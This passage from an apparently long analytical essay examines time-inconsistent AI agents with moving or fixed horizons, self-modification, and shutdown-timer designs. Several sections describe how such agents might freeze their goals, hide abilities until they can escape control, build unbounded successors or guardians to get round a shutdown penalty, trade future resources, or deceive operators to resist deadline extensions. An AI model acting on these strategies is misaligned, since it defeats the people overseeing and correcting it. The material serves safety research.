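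Miller and Yampolskiy consider an unpleasant way of making constraints hold, in which the present self might reduce its later self's intelligence and resources, or corrupt the information that reaches it. The weakened self would know what its predecessor wanted, and that its predecessor could make much better decisions. Since the two selves mostly agree, it might follow the old plan rather than risk a bad mistake. Miller and Yampolskiy note that this is dangerous, and that it fails if the later self could face more situations than its predecessor can give instructions for. A short window makes the method more practical because there is less to foresee. An agent with H = 3 needs instructions for only two further steps, far fewer than an agent with a window of a million steps.

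A rule made in advance can also turn out badly when circumstances change, which is why the agent with the one-hour task did better to leave the day open, even though its later selves procrastinate. An agent that could change its later selves' weights would do better still, because its successor would decide each day whether the task was worth doing, but would decide as the first self wanted. This avoids the inflexibility that is one of the main reasons people seldom buy commitment devices.

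A constraint can also target the wrong thing. Tyson models partial commitment by requiring each self to finish its window with the stock the original plan called for at that date. This helps a consumer whose original plan covered a whole life. It would not change what the agent with 12 units does, because the original plan calls for an empty stock at the end of step 4 and the self at step 2 already intends to have used everything by then.

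### Which self sets the date

Every self would like to replace the moving window with a fixed deadline, but each would choose a different deadline. With H = 3, the self at step 1 wants a deadline at step 3, and the self at step 2 wants one at step 4. The first self that both foresees this conflict and has the means to end it sets the deadline, and no later self wants a different one.

The deadline is therefore H − 1 steps after the modification. If H = 3, an agent that learns to edit its weights at step 50 will set a deadline of 52. Even if its designers know H exactly, they may not know when the agent will stop caring about its work, because that depends on when it learns to edit its weights. A naive agent may gain this ability and never use it.

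An earlier self that can't freeze its window may still benefit if its successor does. In the example, if the self at step 2 freezes its window, the agent consumes 4, then 8/3 at each of the next three steps, and the first self's score rises from about 19 to about 28. If the agent waits until step 3, the first self gains nothing, because the self at step 3 consumes 16/9 either way. A first self that expects its successor to freeze its window would give up at most about 2.8 units to freeze its own immediately, compared with 4 if it expects no later self to do so.

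The first self would also accept a deadline that was slightly too late. If all 12 units went to an agent with a deadline of 4, it would consume 3 at each step and score 27, more than the 19 from unbound later selves. With a deadline of 5, the score falls to about 14, so the first self would rather leave its window moving. Designers who want a particular deadline could avoid this problem by building it in from the start. That would fit the advice of Miller and Yampolskiy, who urge programmers to choose time-consistent preferences if they have a choice.

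### Why an agent might leave itself alone

Miller and Yampolskiy give six reasons why an inconsistent agent might not modify its preferences, or might not do so immediately. The simplest is that its creators may have prevented it from doing so. In that case premise 4 does not hold, and the agent has to rely on outside constraints or plan around its later selves.

The agent may also be able to modify itself but not want to, for example because its utility function penalises modification directly. In the example with 12 units, the penalty would have to outweigh the loss of a third of the stock. Everitt and colleagues warn that a general penalty also discourages useful changes, such as faster code that behaves the same way, and that it may be hard to write an exception for those alone.

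Miller and Yampolskiy also describe a person who is attracted to very charitable people but dislikes coming second to strangers. Such a person might prefer to live with the conflict, because removing it would change too much of who they are. But this person's conflict is between two things they want at the same time, whereas an agent that freezes its window doesn't have to give up anything it wants now.

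An agent that can bind its later selves by other means has less need to change its goals. But if both methods are equally easy to use, changing its goals has the advantages already described. Its later selves can adapt to circumstances, and none of them tries to undo the change.

The agent might also hide its ability until it is strong enough to escape human control, but a short-sighted agent may not have the patience. With H = 3, no self gains from a plan whose benefits arrive four steps later, and each self that waits lets the deadline move past the date that self wants. Such an agent might still delay the change if people would notice it and interfere at once, since the resulting loss would fall inside its window.

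Modification also takes time. Miller and Yampolskiy imagine an AGI racing to claim the resources of an expanding universe, where a delay of a few nanoseconds puts some of them permanently out of reach. An agent that cares only about the next hour has no use for distant galaxies, but modification still takes up part of its window. A modification that takes one step uses a third of the window if H is 3 and a thousandth if H is 1,000. For the shortest windows, the time lost could outweigh the benefit of the change.

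The last of the six reasons comes from physics. The modified weights depend on how much time has passed since the change, which under relativity depends on the agent's speed and the gravity around it. A later self only partly bound might travel near the speed of light, or stay close to a black hole, to affect how much time counts as having passed. The agent could also send a copy of itself to another solar system and find on its return that the two disagreed.

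A computer's clock raises a similar problem without space travel. If an agent's deadline depends on what the clock reads, the agent can collect more rewards before the deadline by slowing the clock. Even a successor with the intended weights might do this. To get the successor it wants, the present self has to tie the deadline to the actual passage of time rather than to a reading the successor can alter.

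### Whether a rational agent has to keep its goals

Freezing a window is a way of keeping a goal, and some philosophers deny that rationality requires this. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, criticise the idea that a rational agent will tend to preserve its goals because this makes it better at achieving them. They distinguish means-rationality, taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, choosing one's ends for good reasons. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal never fails to take a required means to a goal it has, because by the time the goal goes unachieved, the agent no longer has it.

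If this is right, a receding-horizon agent does nothing irrational when it lets its window slide. At step 2 it consumes 8/3 instead of 4, but it no longer has the goal that made 4 the best choice.

A critic in the online discussion of the paper adapts one of its examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and she knows that she will lose this goal unless she presses a button on the first day. The critic thinks she is irrational when she decides not to press it, because at that moment she still wants a blue wall and must keep the goal to get one. Southan and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that means-rationality doesn't forbid an agent from setting itself up to fail at a goal that it will no longer have when the failure comes. The critic answers that Marian is irrational because she neglects a necessary means, whether or not she ever counts as having failed.

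Another commenter points out that an agent needs to plan only two steps ahead to have a reason to keep its goal, because changing the goal at the first step could lead to a bad choice at the second. It has no such reason if the new goal would lead to the same second choice. Both points also hold for moving windows, where only an agent with H of 2 or more can have a motive to bind its next self.

The frozen-window argument doesn't depend on which view of rationality is right. It concerns an agent that maximizes the expected total within its present window, and such an agent will pick a score of 64 over one of 19 even if settling for 19 would be permissible. In the discussion, Southan agrees that preserving a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and explains that the paper doesn't predict what agents will do.

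To predict the agent's choice, we need to know how it evaluates its future. One participant in the discussion contrasts an agent that judges every future state by the goal it has now with an agent that judges each state by the goal it will have then. The second kind of agent wouldn't object to a sliding window, but, like the chess player that rewrites its utility function, it would want to give itself goals that are very easy to achieve. The participant knew of no satisfactory way to specify an agent that neither protects its goals nor swaps them for easy ones.

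### An agent that can't trust what it builds

The legal scholar Peter Salib raises a more practical difficulty in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). He argues that most AI systems able to improve themselves would have good reason not to, because a more capable successor with different goals would threaten its maker just as it would threaten people.

An AI system can't avoid the danger just by training its successor on the same rewards, because trained systems often learn to value something that happened to accompany reward in training. Salib imagines a system rewarded for making paper clips that comes to value bending metal. Its successor, trained on the same rewards, might find that casting is more efficient and come to value that instead. In a real experiment, a system was rewarded for opening chests in an environment where keys were scarcer than chests. When researchers moved it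 to one with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for.

Salib expects AI systems to recognise this danger first, then become able to improve themselves, and only later become able to align a successor, meaning make it share their goals. They would therefore choose to stay at roughly human ability until they had solved alignment, after which they would have little to fear. Salib suggests that a system might even gladly accept being replaced if the new one were perfectly aligned with its highest priorities.

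Whether this stops a receding-horizon agent from freezing its window depends on how the agent stores its horizon. If the horizon is a number in a planning program, the agent can edit that number without training anything, and Salib's problem hardly arises. If the horizon is a habit learned in training, it is probably spread across billions of parameters that nobody knows how to read. The agent would then have to retrain itself or build a new system, and could end up with a successor that had the wrong deadline or none.

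A new system poses a further risk to an agent whose goal refers to itself. Salib thinks such goals are likely to be the default, since training usually rewards a system for what it does and not for what others do. An agent that values only its own consumption would regard even an exact copy as a competitor for the 12 units, so it would rather edit its own weights than hand the stock to another system, however well designed.

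But a receding-horizon agent has less to lose from a risky modification than the systems Salib has in mind. Those systems keep their goals if they do nothing, whereas a receding-horizon agent that does nothing still gets a later self with different goals. Suppose a failed attempt to freeze the window in the 12-unit example would produce a patient exponential discounter. The first self should make the attempt if the chance of success is above about 79%. A fixed-deadline agent with the same 12 units and a deadline of 3 can already expect a score of 64 if it leaves itself alone, so it has no reason to accept any risk.

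## The successor a fixed-deadline agent would choose

A fixed-deadline agent gains nothing by binding its later selves, since by Theorem 13 of Lattimore and Hutter they will carry out its plan anyway. It would reject any constraint that used up resources or stopped them from adapting to new information. A successor with the agent's deadline is the best it can choose, unless a more capable one is available.

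The agent cares about the horizon of a successor that takes over before the deadline. In the example with 12 units and a deadline of 3, a successor with a deadline of 4 would save 3 units for step 4, so it is only as good for the agent as a successor with the right deadline and 9 units. The agent would give up to 3 units to avoid a deadline one step too late. But if the successor takes over after step 3, its horizon makes no difference to the agent, whose total is already complete. The agent would then give up nothing to get a successor, prevent one, or choose its goals.

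The agent therefore doesn't care in itself whether its successor lives longer. It objects only if the successor would save for later something the agent wants used before the deadline.

### Utility functions with an end date

The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that a machine might resist shutdown because it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. The AI safety researcher known online as davidad replies that it can still fetch the coffee today if it's dead tomorrow. davidad thinks the idea is probably not new but deserves to be better known, and has worked out a version in which the agent has a positive reason to be switched off by a set time.

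A time-bounded utility function consists of a number of steps τ and a reward function for each step from 0 to τ − 1. AI theorists usually assume that the same reward function applies forever, with exponential discounting. But an agent with a clock can have a different reward function at every step and still be time-consistent, as long as each one is tied to a particular date.

Two such functions can follow one another. If the first has length τ₁ and rewards R₁, and the second has length τ₂ and rewards R₂, the joined function has length τ₁ + τ₂, and its reward at step t is

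R₁(t) if t < τ₁, and R₂(t − τ₁) otherwise.

If a ten-step task comes before a five-step task, for example, step 12 overall is step 2 of the second task. The agent gives the second task's rewards full weight from the start, so during the first task it won't use up something it will need for the second. An agent that cared only about the first task, and got the second as a new goal at step 10, would have no reason to save anything for the second.

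Reinforcement learning needs only a small change to handle these functions. The system learns to estimate how much reward it can still collect, and this estimate must now take the time as an input and equal zero after the last step.

### The shutdown timer

davidad's timer joins two of these functions. The first covers a task of τ steps, where the reward at each step lies between a lowest value L and a highest value U. The second covers a single step after the task. Its reward is 0 if the agent has shut down by then, and otherwise it is a penalty of

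C · τ · (U − L),

where C is a number above 1 that the designer picks. Since τ · (U − L) is the difference between the best and the worst possible result on the task, failing to shut down costs C times as much as the task could ever be worth.

davidad proves that an optimal agent will then shut down with a probability of at least 1 − 1/C, provided that some policy is certain to shut it down in time. Suppose the best policy left a chance of more than 1/C that the agent was still running. The agent could earn at most τU from the task, and its expected penalty would be more than τ(U − L), so its expected total would be below τL. But a policy that is certain to shut down pays no penalty and earns at least τL. It would therefore be better than the supposed best policy, which is a contradiction.

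For a task of 100 steps with rewards between 0 and 1, setting C = 20 makes the penalty 2,000 points and guarantees at least a 95% chance of shutdown. Raising C to 1,000 makes the penalty 100,000 points and increases the minimum chance of shutdown to 99.9%.

A fixed deadline doesn't make an agent accept an earlier shutdown. davidad imagines a robot that learns to fold laundry with a horizon of ten minutes. If taking over the world takes at least a day, the robot has no reason to start. But if it could protect itself from interruption in two minutes, doing so might be worthwhile when it sees more than a 20% chance that someone will switch it off too soon. It would lose a fifth of its folding time by protecting itself, and all of it if it were interrupted at the start. If interruptions came halfway through on average, it would lose only half the time to them, and the threshold would rise to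 40%. An agent with no end date has a much stronger motive to protect itself, since it multiplies even a tiny chance of shutdown by all the reward it could ever collect.

Soares and colleagues wanted a button that would switch an agent from its normal utility function to one that favours shutdown. Such a button gives the agent a reason to influence whether anyone presses it. With a timer, the switch depends on how long the agent has been running, which the agent can't influence, but neither can its operators. A commenter on davidad's proposal pointed out that the agent accepts no correction during its working day, and davidad agreed that the timer belongs under "bounded optimisation" more than under corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction.

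### What counts as having shut down

Another commenter objected that a time-bounded agent that builds successors has no reason to avoid building one without a time limit. This is correct for any successor that does no harm before the deadline. Because the agent is otherwise indifferent, a trivial advantage could decide which successor it builds. If the laundry robot needs a program to sort socks, and the quickest one to set up is a general planner with no end date, the robot will choose that planner even if it saves only one second.

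The timer penalises the agent for still running, but whether it penalises a successor depends on how the designer defines shutdown. If the definition covers only the original machine, the agent can copy a planner to another computer, switch itself off and incur no penalty. A third commenter noted that the agent has no obvious incentive to do this, but that the timer doesn't discourage it in the way it discourages staying on.

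A designer could require that nothing the agent built or started is still running. The proof still holds under this stricter condition if some policy is certain to meet it. The agent would then have reason to avoid leaving a long-lived successor, because doing so would incur the penalty.

But the condition can also be too broad. If it counts every person whose later actions depend on the robot's work as a successor, it includes the owner of the laundry, who will put on a clean shirt because the robot folded it. The robot would then have a reason to interfere with people. Limiting the condition to software that the agent wrote or launched avoids this, but leaves out a person whom the agent persuades to launch the software after the agent has gone.

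### Selling what comes after the deadline

An agent that doesn't care what happens after its deadline may still be able to trade resources from that period for help now. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth pointed out that other agents may care about the long term and be willing to make such a trade. The laundry robot might build a long-lived AI that seizes resources, and trade those future resources for help with folding in the next ten minutes. davidad agreed and added this case to the proposal. The timer doesn't counteract this, since it only avoids creating new long-term incentives of its own.

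The robot would sell resources that become available only after the deadline for any payment that covers its costs, because those resources are worth nothing to it. An agent that cared about the future would charge for what it was giving up. The robot has to be paid before the deadline, so the buyer has to trust that the resources will follow, but once paid, the robot is indifferent to whether they do. A careful buyer would therefore ask to see a working long-lived successor, already committed to delivering the resources, before paying.

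Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has a similar worry about what it calls fitness-seekers, AI systems that aim for things like reward in training or being deployed. Its *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) warns that many of them take so little to satisfy that other misaligned AIs, or people trying to take power, could easily win them over. Doing so might not require infiltrating the AI project, since some fitness-seekers may respond to incentives from outside it. Developers can make offers too, and in March 2026 Mallen, a Redwood researcher, published a case for giving AI systems what they want when doing so takes few resources.

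A shorter horizon limits the trade because fewer returns arrive in time. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) suggests a system that cares only about the return on a single action might be just as useful as one that cares about the whole episode, but less likely to take over.

The buyer doesn't have to be far-sighted. Another commenter noted that a series of time-bounded agents with overlapping lifetimes could trade with one another and together produce long-term power-seeking. Suppose a machine costs 4 units to build now and yields 10 units at step 10. An agent with a deadline of 3 would never build it for its own use, but would build it to sell if an agent with a deadline of 5 would pay more than 4 units for it at step 3. That agent would pay if it could sell the machine to one with a deadline of 7, and so on until the machine reaches an agent that is still there at step 10. Each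 seller is paid by its deadline, so these trades don't depend on promises to agents that have already acted, which is what made the deals among an agent's own selves fragile.

People can use the same kind of chain deliberately. Redwood Research's *Recursive forecasting* (2026) proposes a way to get long-range forecasts from a model that cares only about results it will see soon. Asked in January about an event in December, the model predicts what it will predict in February, and its February prediction determines its January reward. Each later prediction is scored against the next month's in the same way, except the last, which is scored against what actually happens. The model can therefore make a forecast about December in January without needing to care about anything more than a month away.

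Imitation can also lead a time-bounded agent to serve long-term aims. davidad notes that if the task is to imitate people, who care about the distant future, a good imitation includes their pursuit of long-term power. An imitator with a ten-minute deadline, if asked to design a successor, would design the one the person it imitates would have wanted.

### Cutting off the buyers

A designer could prevent these trades by isolating the agent from anyone who might offer it one. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, describe a theoretical agent called BoMAI that cares only about reward in its current episode. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages and types in replies and rewards. Pressing the button to open the door ends the episode before the door opens, and the agent gets zero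 reward for any remaining steps. By the time BoMAI can affect anything outside, it has received all the rewards it cares about, so it has no use for power over the outside world. The sealed room also prevents anyone outside from trading with it before its deadline.

The operator is still in the room and controls the reward. Cohen and colleagues consider whether BoMAI might threaten to cause damage outside unless it gets a high reward. It would have no reason to call off the threat, because it doesn't care what happens there. They don't think this is extremely dangerous, because BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. This reply doesn't help if the operator wants the design of a long-lived AI system. The operator can offer reward in exchange for the design, and BoMAI has no reason to refuse.

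Cohen and colleagues also point out that the recorded reward for an episode could change after the episode ends, because the computer stores BoMAI's rewards in memory, which someone can alter later. BoMAI might therefore consider whether it could trick the operator into starting some process, after leaving the room, that would raise the recorded reward. Events after the deadline would then matter to the agent if the recorded number is what counts.

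Cohen and colleagues address this by making BoMAI favour world models that need little memory during an episode. A model that tracks the outside world during the episode needs more memory than one that treats it as frozen until the door opens. An agent that plans with the frozen model expects to gain nothing from events outside. Cohen and colleagues prove that, as the penalty on memory becomes more severe, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only harmless models approaches 1. The proof assumes that any accurate but harmful model needs more memory than the true one. They compared ten simulated environments and found that the larger ones tended to need larger neural networks, which they describe as preliminary evidence for this assumption.

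*Open Problems with Myopia* gives a toy example in which an agent can press one of two buttons. DEFERENCE costs it 1 point and gives 10 points to the agent from the previous episode, while STOP earns it 1 point and ends the environment. The post raises the possibility that the later agent might defer because it suspects that its predecessor is simulating it to decide whether to let it exist. A predecessor that can choose its successor will want one that presses DEFERENCE, even though the successor acts only after the predecessor's episode is over.

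### Not knowing whether time is up

A real agent can't be certain what time it is. One commenter objected that a time-bounded agent with any doubt about the time will keep acting after its deadline, in case its clock is wrong.

Before the deadline, a small doubt about the clock barely changes how much the agent consumes. Suppose the agent with 12 units and a deadline of 3 thinks there is a 1% chance that its clock is one step fast, so that step 4 on the clock is really step 3. It then gives step 4 on the clock a weight of 0.01. With logarithmic satisfaction, it consumes about 3.99 units at each of the first three steps and keeps about 0.04 for the fourth.

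When the clock reads step 4, the same doubt determines everything the agent does. If its deadline has passed, nothing it does has any value, so it can act entirely on the 1% chance that time remains. It will protect its last 0.04 units and resist interruption. It is no longer indifferent between successors and slightly prefers one that shares its goal and will carry on in case the clock was wrong. Because an agent can seldom rule out larger clock errors completely, its weights may never quite reach zero.

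The shutdown timer instead makes the agent stop early if it can't trust its clock. With a task of 100 steps, rewards between 0 and 1 and C = 20, the agent loses 2,000 points for running past the end, while it gains at most 1 from another step of work. It will therefore skip that step if it thinks the chance of a penalty is above about 0.05%. davidad adds that an optimal agent wouldn't tamper with its own clock, because tampering would make it run too long and incur the penalty, which it already counts as a loss.

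But the timer creates a new doubt about whether the agent has really shut down. A commenter worried that the agent would want to keep some control over the world afterwards, so that something could "swoop in" and switch it off if the first attempt failed. The agent would then have a reason to build a successor for this purpose, though it wouldn't care what else the successor did.

davidad's first reply is that the proof already assumes a policy that is certain to shut the agent down, which makes a guardian unnecessary. The commenter answered that no such policy exists, because a sensible agent never treats a fact about the world as completely certain. If the surest policy leaves a chance ε of failure, the steps of davidad's proof still guarantee shutdown with a probability of at least 1 − 1/C − ε. The guarantee is therefore only slightly weaker, but the agent now has something to gain from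 a guardian.

How much it has to gain depends on C. The table uses the 100-point task again, with ε equal to one in a thousand.

| C | Penalty for still running | What a perfect guardian is worth to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2,000 | 2 points |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 100 points |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 points |

davidad's second reply is that building a guardian won't be worth the cost as long as the designer doesn't demand a guarantee stronger than the surest policy can provide, which here means keeping C at or below 1,000. But with C = 1,000 a guardian is already worth as much as the entire task, so C has to be well below that limit.

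It may make sense for the agent to build even a guardian worth 2 points if it gives up nothing by doing so. The commenter pointed out that an agent that finishes its task with half a day left will use the time to gain any remaining expected reward, however small. davidad agreed that it would probably help to combine the timer with satisficing, where an agent stops looking for improvements once a result is good enough, or to have the agent use as little energy as possible once it can't improve its result.

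The guardian needs to exist only briefly, because the penalty applies for a single step in the example and the agent doesn't care whether anyone switches it back on afterwards. The guardian would have a reason to stay longer only if the agent were also unsure of the date.

Another participant worried that after the deadline the agent might try to build a time machine to improve its past rewards. davidad replied that this could gain the agent at most τ · (U − L), while the penalty for failing to shut down is C times that much. Existing reinforcement learning methods also assume that nothing can change past rewards.

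In a separate discussion of shutdown rewards, a participant proposed a clock that would be very hard to corrupt. Ten years before starting the AI, its designers would launch a space probe that broadcasts the time with a cryptographic signature, and the AI would accept no other clock. To forge a different time, the AI would have to chase down the probe or break the encryption, and either would take far longer than the day it has to work. But a signature proves who sent a message, not that the message is recent, so the AI might still gain time by delaying the signal or replaying an old one.

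### Renewing the deadline

So far nobody has changed the agent's deadline while it is running. An operator who is happy with the agent's work may want to extend the deadline. The calculation below is new and doesn't come from davidad's proposal or the discussion of it.

Suppose the agent with a deadline of 3 has consumed 4 of its 12 units and plans to consume 4 more in each of steps 2 and 3. If the operator moves the deadline to step 4 before the agent acts, the agent will divide the remaining 8 units among three steps and consume 8/3 in each. Its old weights cover only steps 2 and 3, so by those weights the new plan is as good as having 16/3 units and the old deadline. Just before the change, the agent would therefore give up as much as 8 − 16/3 = 8/3 units, a third of its remaining stock, to prevent it.

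The next table shows how the conflict depends on when the operator makes the change. The last column lists what the agent would give up at the start of step 2 if it knew the change was coming.

| When the deadline moves from 3 to 4 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Would give up to prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 4 | 4 | 0 | – |
| Before step 2 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 2.67 units (33%) |
| Between steps 2 and 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.34 units (29%) |
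| After step 3 | 4 | 4 | only what the operator supplies | 0 |

If the operator waits until the deadline has passed, no conflict arises, because no self up to step 3 gives any weight to step 4. None of them will try to win a renewal either, so they have one less reason to flatter or deceive the operator.

The prospect of an early extension gives a fixed-deadline agent a motive for binding, which it otherwise lacks. It might hide its settings from the operator, spend its stock before the change, or hand the stock to a successor whose deadline nobody can edit. The operator can remove this motive by supplying 4 more units along with the extra step. The agent then consumes 4 units at each of steps 2, 3 and 4, and is no worse off as measured by its old weights. If the operator supplied fewer than 4 extra units, the agent would still resist the extension, and if the operator supplied more, it would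 try to get the extension.

If an operator extends a system's deadline by one step at every step, the system becomes a receding-horizon agent, and each self has a reason to stop the next extension. The same system would care about one episode at a time if the operator renewed the deadline only after it had run out. It could then run for just as long without having a reason to resist renewal.

One commenter on davidad's timer proposed a procedure that fits the safer schedule. The agent runs until its time limit, when it pauses. People then deliberate over whether to stop there or let it continue with a new limit. They can shorten the limits as their agents become more dangerous. davidad approved, provided the pause also interrupts training. Otherwise, rewards collected after the pause could shape how the agent behaves before it, and the agent might learn to care about being restarted.

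davidad uses this pattern at two levels in a larger plan for safe AI. According to the discussion of the timer, a top-level agent runs for a matter of days before people decide whether to redeploy it. It gives most of its tasks to narrower agents with much tighter limits, and decides for itself whether to redeploy those. In the plan itself, davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), suggests a limit of some decades for the top level. The limit would have to balance the harm of locking in one policy for that long against the time people need to solve a more ambitious form of alignment. davidad has since marked this draft as largely outdated.

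A deadline doesn't restrain the agent before it arrives, so it matters whether the deadline is days or decades away. davidad warns that any agent with enough time and ability to save the world would also have enough to take control of it. Such an agent would probably seize control to protect its reward function for the rest of its term, and the damage might be hard to repair afterwards.

Waiting for the deadline to pass also has a drawback, even for a modest task, because the agent has no reason to leave anything for its next term. In the example it consumes its last 4 units at step 3, and the renewed agent starts with nothing unless the operator has kept a supply out of its reach. The operator could instead write the original reward function so that it also rewards whatever remains after step 3, using the same logarithm as for consumption. The agent would then consume 3 of its 12 units at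 each step and leave 3 for the next term.

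## Not caring past the horizon and not seeing past it

A fixed-deadline agent can behave like a receding-horizon agent if it can't see far enough ahead. Suppose an agent has 12 units to consume by step 12. With logarithmic satisfaction, its best plan is to consume 1 unit at each step. But its planning program covers only three steps at a time and leaves out everything later. The agent therefore consumes 4 units at step 1, 8/3 at step 2 and 16/9 at step 3, just like the earlier agent that cared about only three steps at a time.

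The receding-horizon agent gives no weight to rewards beyond its window, however well it can predict them. The agent with the deadline of 12 values those rewards but can't predict or compute that far. By its own goal, it makes a mistake when it consumes 4 units at step 1, whereas the receding-horizon agent is not mistaken about anything. The argument for freezing a window assumes that the agent doesn't care about rewards beyond it, so we need to know whether an agent doesn't care about them or can't foresee them before we can say what successor it would choose.

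### The edge of the search

Chess programs can't look ahead to the end of the game. A simple program searches a fixed number of plies (single moves by either side) and scores the positions where the search stops, mostly by counting pieces. A program that searches only one ply may capture a defended rook with its queen because its search stops before the opponent takes the queen. Berliner (1973) named such errors the horizon effect in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*.

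A deeper search can produce stranger errors. Berliner (1974), in *Chess as Problem Solving*, describes a position in which Black is about to trap White's bishop, and the program playing White searches three plies. Moving the bishop doesn't save it. But if White first offers a pawn, Black's capture uses up a ply, and the search ends before the bishop is lost. The program gives up the pawn and scores the bishop as safe. On the next move, the search reaches further and finds the same threat, so the program looks for something else to give up. Berliner had seen programs do this for five or six moves in a row and go from well ahead to hopelessly behind.

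Lattimore and Hutter presumed that most strategic games don't involve trade-offs between what lies inside and outside the window, but this position does. The program gives up a pawn to delay a larger loss past its search horizon. That would be the right choice for an agent that cared only about the material on the board three plies from now, but it is a blunder for a program meant to win the game.

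One early remedy was to search the most promising line two plies further. Berliner points out that this catches only threats that take one move to carry out, and that merely shifting the horizon can't solve the problem. Solving it requires a better evaluation of the positions where the search stops.

### Estimating what lies beyond

Engineers use the same kind of judgement in receding-horizon control, also known as model predictive control, which grew up partly in the chemical industry. Bertsekas (2024), in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, describes the usual design. At each step, the controller works out the cheapest sequence of actions for the next ℓ steps, carries out the first action, discards the rest and starts again. The quantity it minimises is

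cost of step 1 + … + cost of step ℓ + terminal cost,

where the terminal cost is an estimate of everything the controller will have to pay after the window closes.

For example, suppose a dripping tap wastes 1 a day until someone pays 3 to repair it. A controller that looks two days ahead and has no terminal cost compares 3 for a repair today with 2 for two days of dripping, so it waits. It makes the same comparison every day and never repairs the tap. If the controller adds a terminal cost of 3 whenever the tap is still dripping at the end of the two days, waiting costs 2 + 3 = 5, so it orders the repair immediately.

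With the correct terminal cost of 3, looking one day ahead is enough, since waiting then costs 1 + 3 = 4. With an estimate of 1.5 the controller has to look two days ahead, and with no estimate it has to look four. *Reinforcement Learning of the Prediction Horizon in Model Predictive Control* (2021) states the general rule that a more accurate terminal cost allows a shorter horizon. Kunisch and Pfeiffer (2018) explain in *The Effect of the Terminal Penalty in Receding Horizon Control* that the controller acts optimally if the terminal cost is exact. They also prove, for one class of problems and one way of approximating the terminal cost, that the remaining error shrinks exponentially as the window gets longer.

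The game-playing program AlphaZero has much the same design. It searches many moves ahead, then scores the resulting positions with a neural network that it trained by playing against itself. According to Bertsekas, the training also produces a player that can choose a move instantly but is too inaccurate to use without the search. Conversely, *Superior Computer Chess with Model Predictive Control, Reinforcement Learning, and Rollout* (2024) notes that searching ahead could not improve on an evaluator that already played perfectly.

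Economists have borrowed this design to describe people. In *Monetary Policy Analysis when Planning Horizons are Finite*, decision makers plan a limited distance ahead and use values learned from experience to judge the position they expect to reach. A household might use a cruder rule, such as Tyson's example of always keeping two years' basic expenses in reserve.

A terminal cost corrects the choices of an agent that cares about what happens past its horizon but can't see that far, bringing them closer to its goal. It would change the goal of an agent that doesn't care what happens past the horizon. If such an agent cares about only two days, the correct terminal cost is zero, and the agent is right to leave the tap dripping.

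### How a patient agent can look impatient

Foresight usually fades gradually instead of stopping at a fixed distance. In *Myopia and Discounting*, Gabaix and Laibson (2017) show that a perfectly patient agent with blurred foresight acts as if it discounted the future. Their example is a driver who cares about the damage a pothole would do but sees it from far away and thinks it is small. By the time the driver can see how large it is, it is too late to swerve.

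In their basic model, the agent wants to know the value u of a reward t periods away. It knows from experience that such rewards have mean zero and variance P. It also imagines the reward and gets an estimate s, which is right on average but has random error. The variance of this error, q·t, grows in proportion to the delay. Rewards and errors are both normally distributed.

A Bayesian agent combines the two sources of information by weighting each by its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance. The weight on the imagined value s is therefore

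(1/(q·t)) / (1/P + 1/(q·t)) = P/(P + q·t) = 1/(1 + αt), where α = q/P.

The remaining weight goes to the prior average, which is zero. The agent's best forecast is thus s/(1 + αt). Since s equals u on average, the average forecast is

u/(1 + αt).

This is the formula for hyperbolic discounting, although the agent gives every period the same weight. The discount rate α is the ratio of the noise in its imagination to the real variation among rewards.

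If the prior average isn't zero, forecasts move towards that average instead. Suppose rewards average 1 and α is 0.1. At a distance of ten periods, a reward of 3 looks like 2 on average, and a reward of 0.5 looks like 0.75. The smaller reward looks larger the further away it is, which ordinary discounting can't produce.

Other patterns of noise give other discount functions. If the agent sees perfectly for the first H steps, counting the present one, and sees nothing after that, its forecasts have a weight of 1 inside the window and 0 outside it. These are the same weights the receding-horizon agent uses, but here they result entirely from how far the agent can see.

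Gabaix and Laibson also link how far an agent can see to its mental capacity. In one version of their model, a future event has N separate features, and imagining n of them t periods ahead takes n·t units of effort. If an event has ten features and the agent has 30 units of effort to spend, it can picture the event completely up to three periods away. At six periods away, it can picture only half the features, and it responds to the event's value half as strongly. Doubling the agent's capacity doubles the distance up to which it can picture an event completely.

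### Changing one's mind without wanting a lock

Miller and Yampolskiy gave their hyperbolic discounter a choice between 16 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday. With α = 1 per day, the patient agent's average forecasts match that discounter's values, so on Monday it too leans towards waiting, but on Tuesday it takes the 16.

But the hyperbolic discounter would rewrite its weights on Monday to make its later self wait, and the patient agent would not. In Gabaix and Laibson's model, the patient agent's forecast on Tuesday contains all the useful information in Monday's, and more. Its goal is the same on both days, so it has no reason to overrule its better-informed later self. An outsider who knew both rewards could help the agent by making it wait, but on Monday the agent can't tell whether its later self will be right to change course.

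The agent's view of a lock depends on whether it expects to learn. An agent that expects its forecasts to improve has a reason to refuse even a free lock. When Gabaix and Laibson extend their model to many periods, they assume that the agent acts as if it will learn nothing new. Such an agent sees neither use nor harm in a lock, and it behaves just like a naive hyperbolic discounter.

Poor forecasting could also explain why so few people buy commitment devices, in addition to the cost and lost flexibility that Laibson described in 2015. Some people who keep changing their minds may forecast poorly without being in conflict with their later selves. Gabaix and Laibson cite an experiment by Blanchard and Hayden in which monkeys seemed to discount rewards by 10% per second in an abstract computer task, but hardly at all when the same delays were part of a foraging task. A pure time preference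 should not depend so much on how familiar the task is. Gabaix and Laibson don't claim that poor forecasting explains all impatience, and they expect it to exist alongside real present bias.

### One investor, two descriptions

Whether an agent doesn't care past its horizon or can't see past it also affects how we should judge a change of plan. Cohen and Elliott (2018), in *Time consistency and moving horizons in risk measures*, study investors who measure risk over a window that moves forward. Banks do this under the Basel II rules, which set a horizon of ten days for market risk and one year for credit risk. The window is limited mainly because nobody can reliably predict markets in the very long term.

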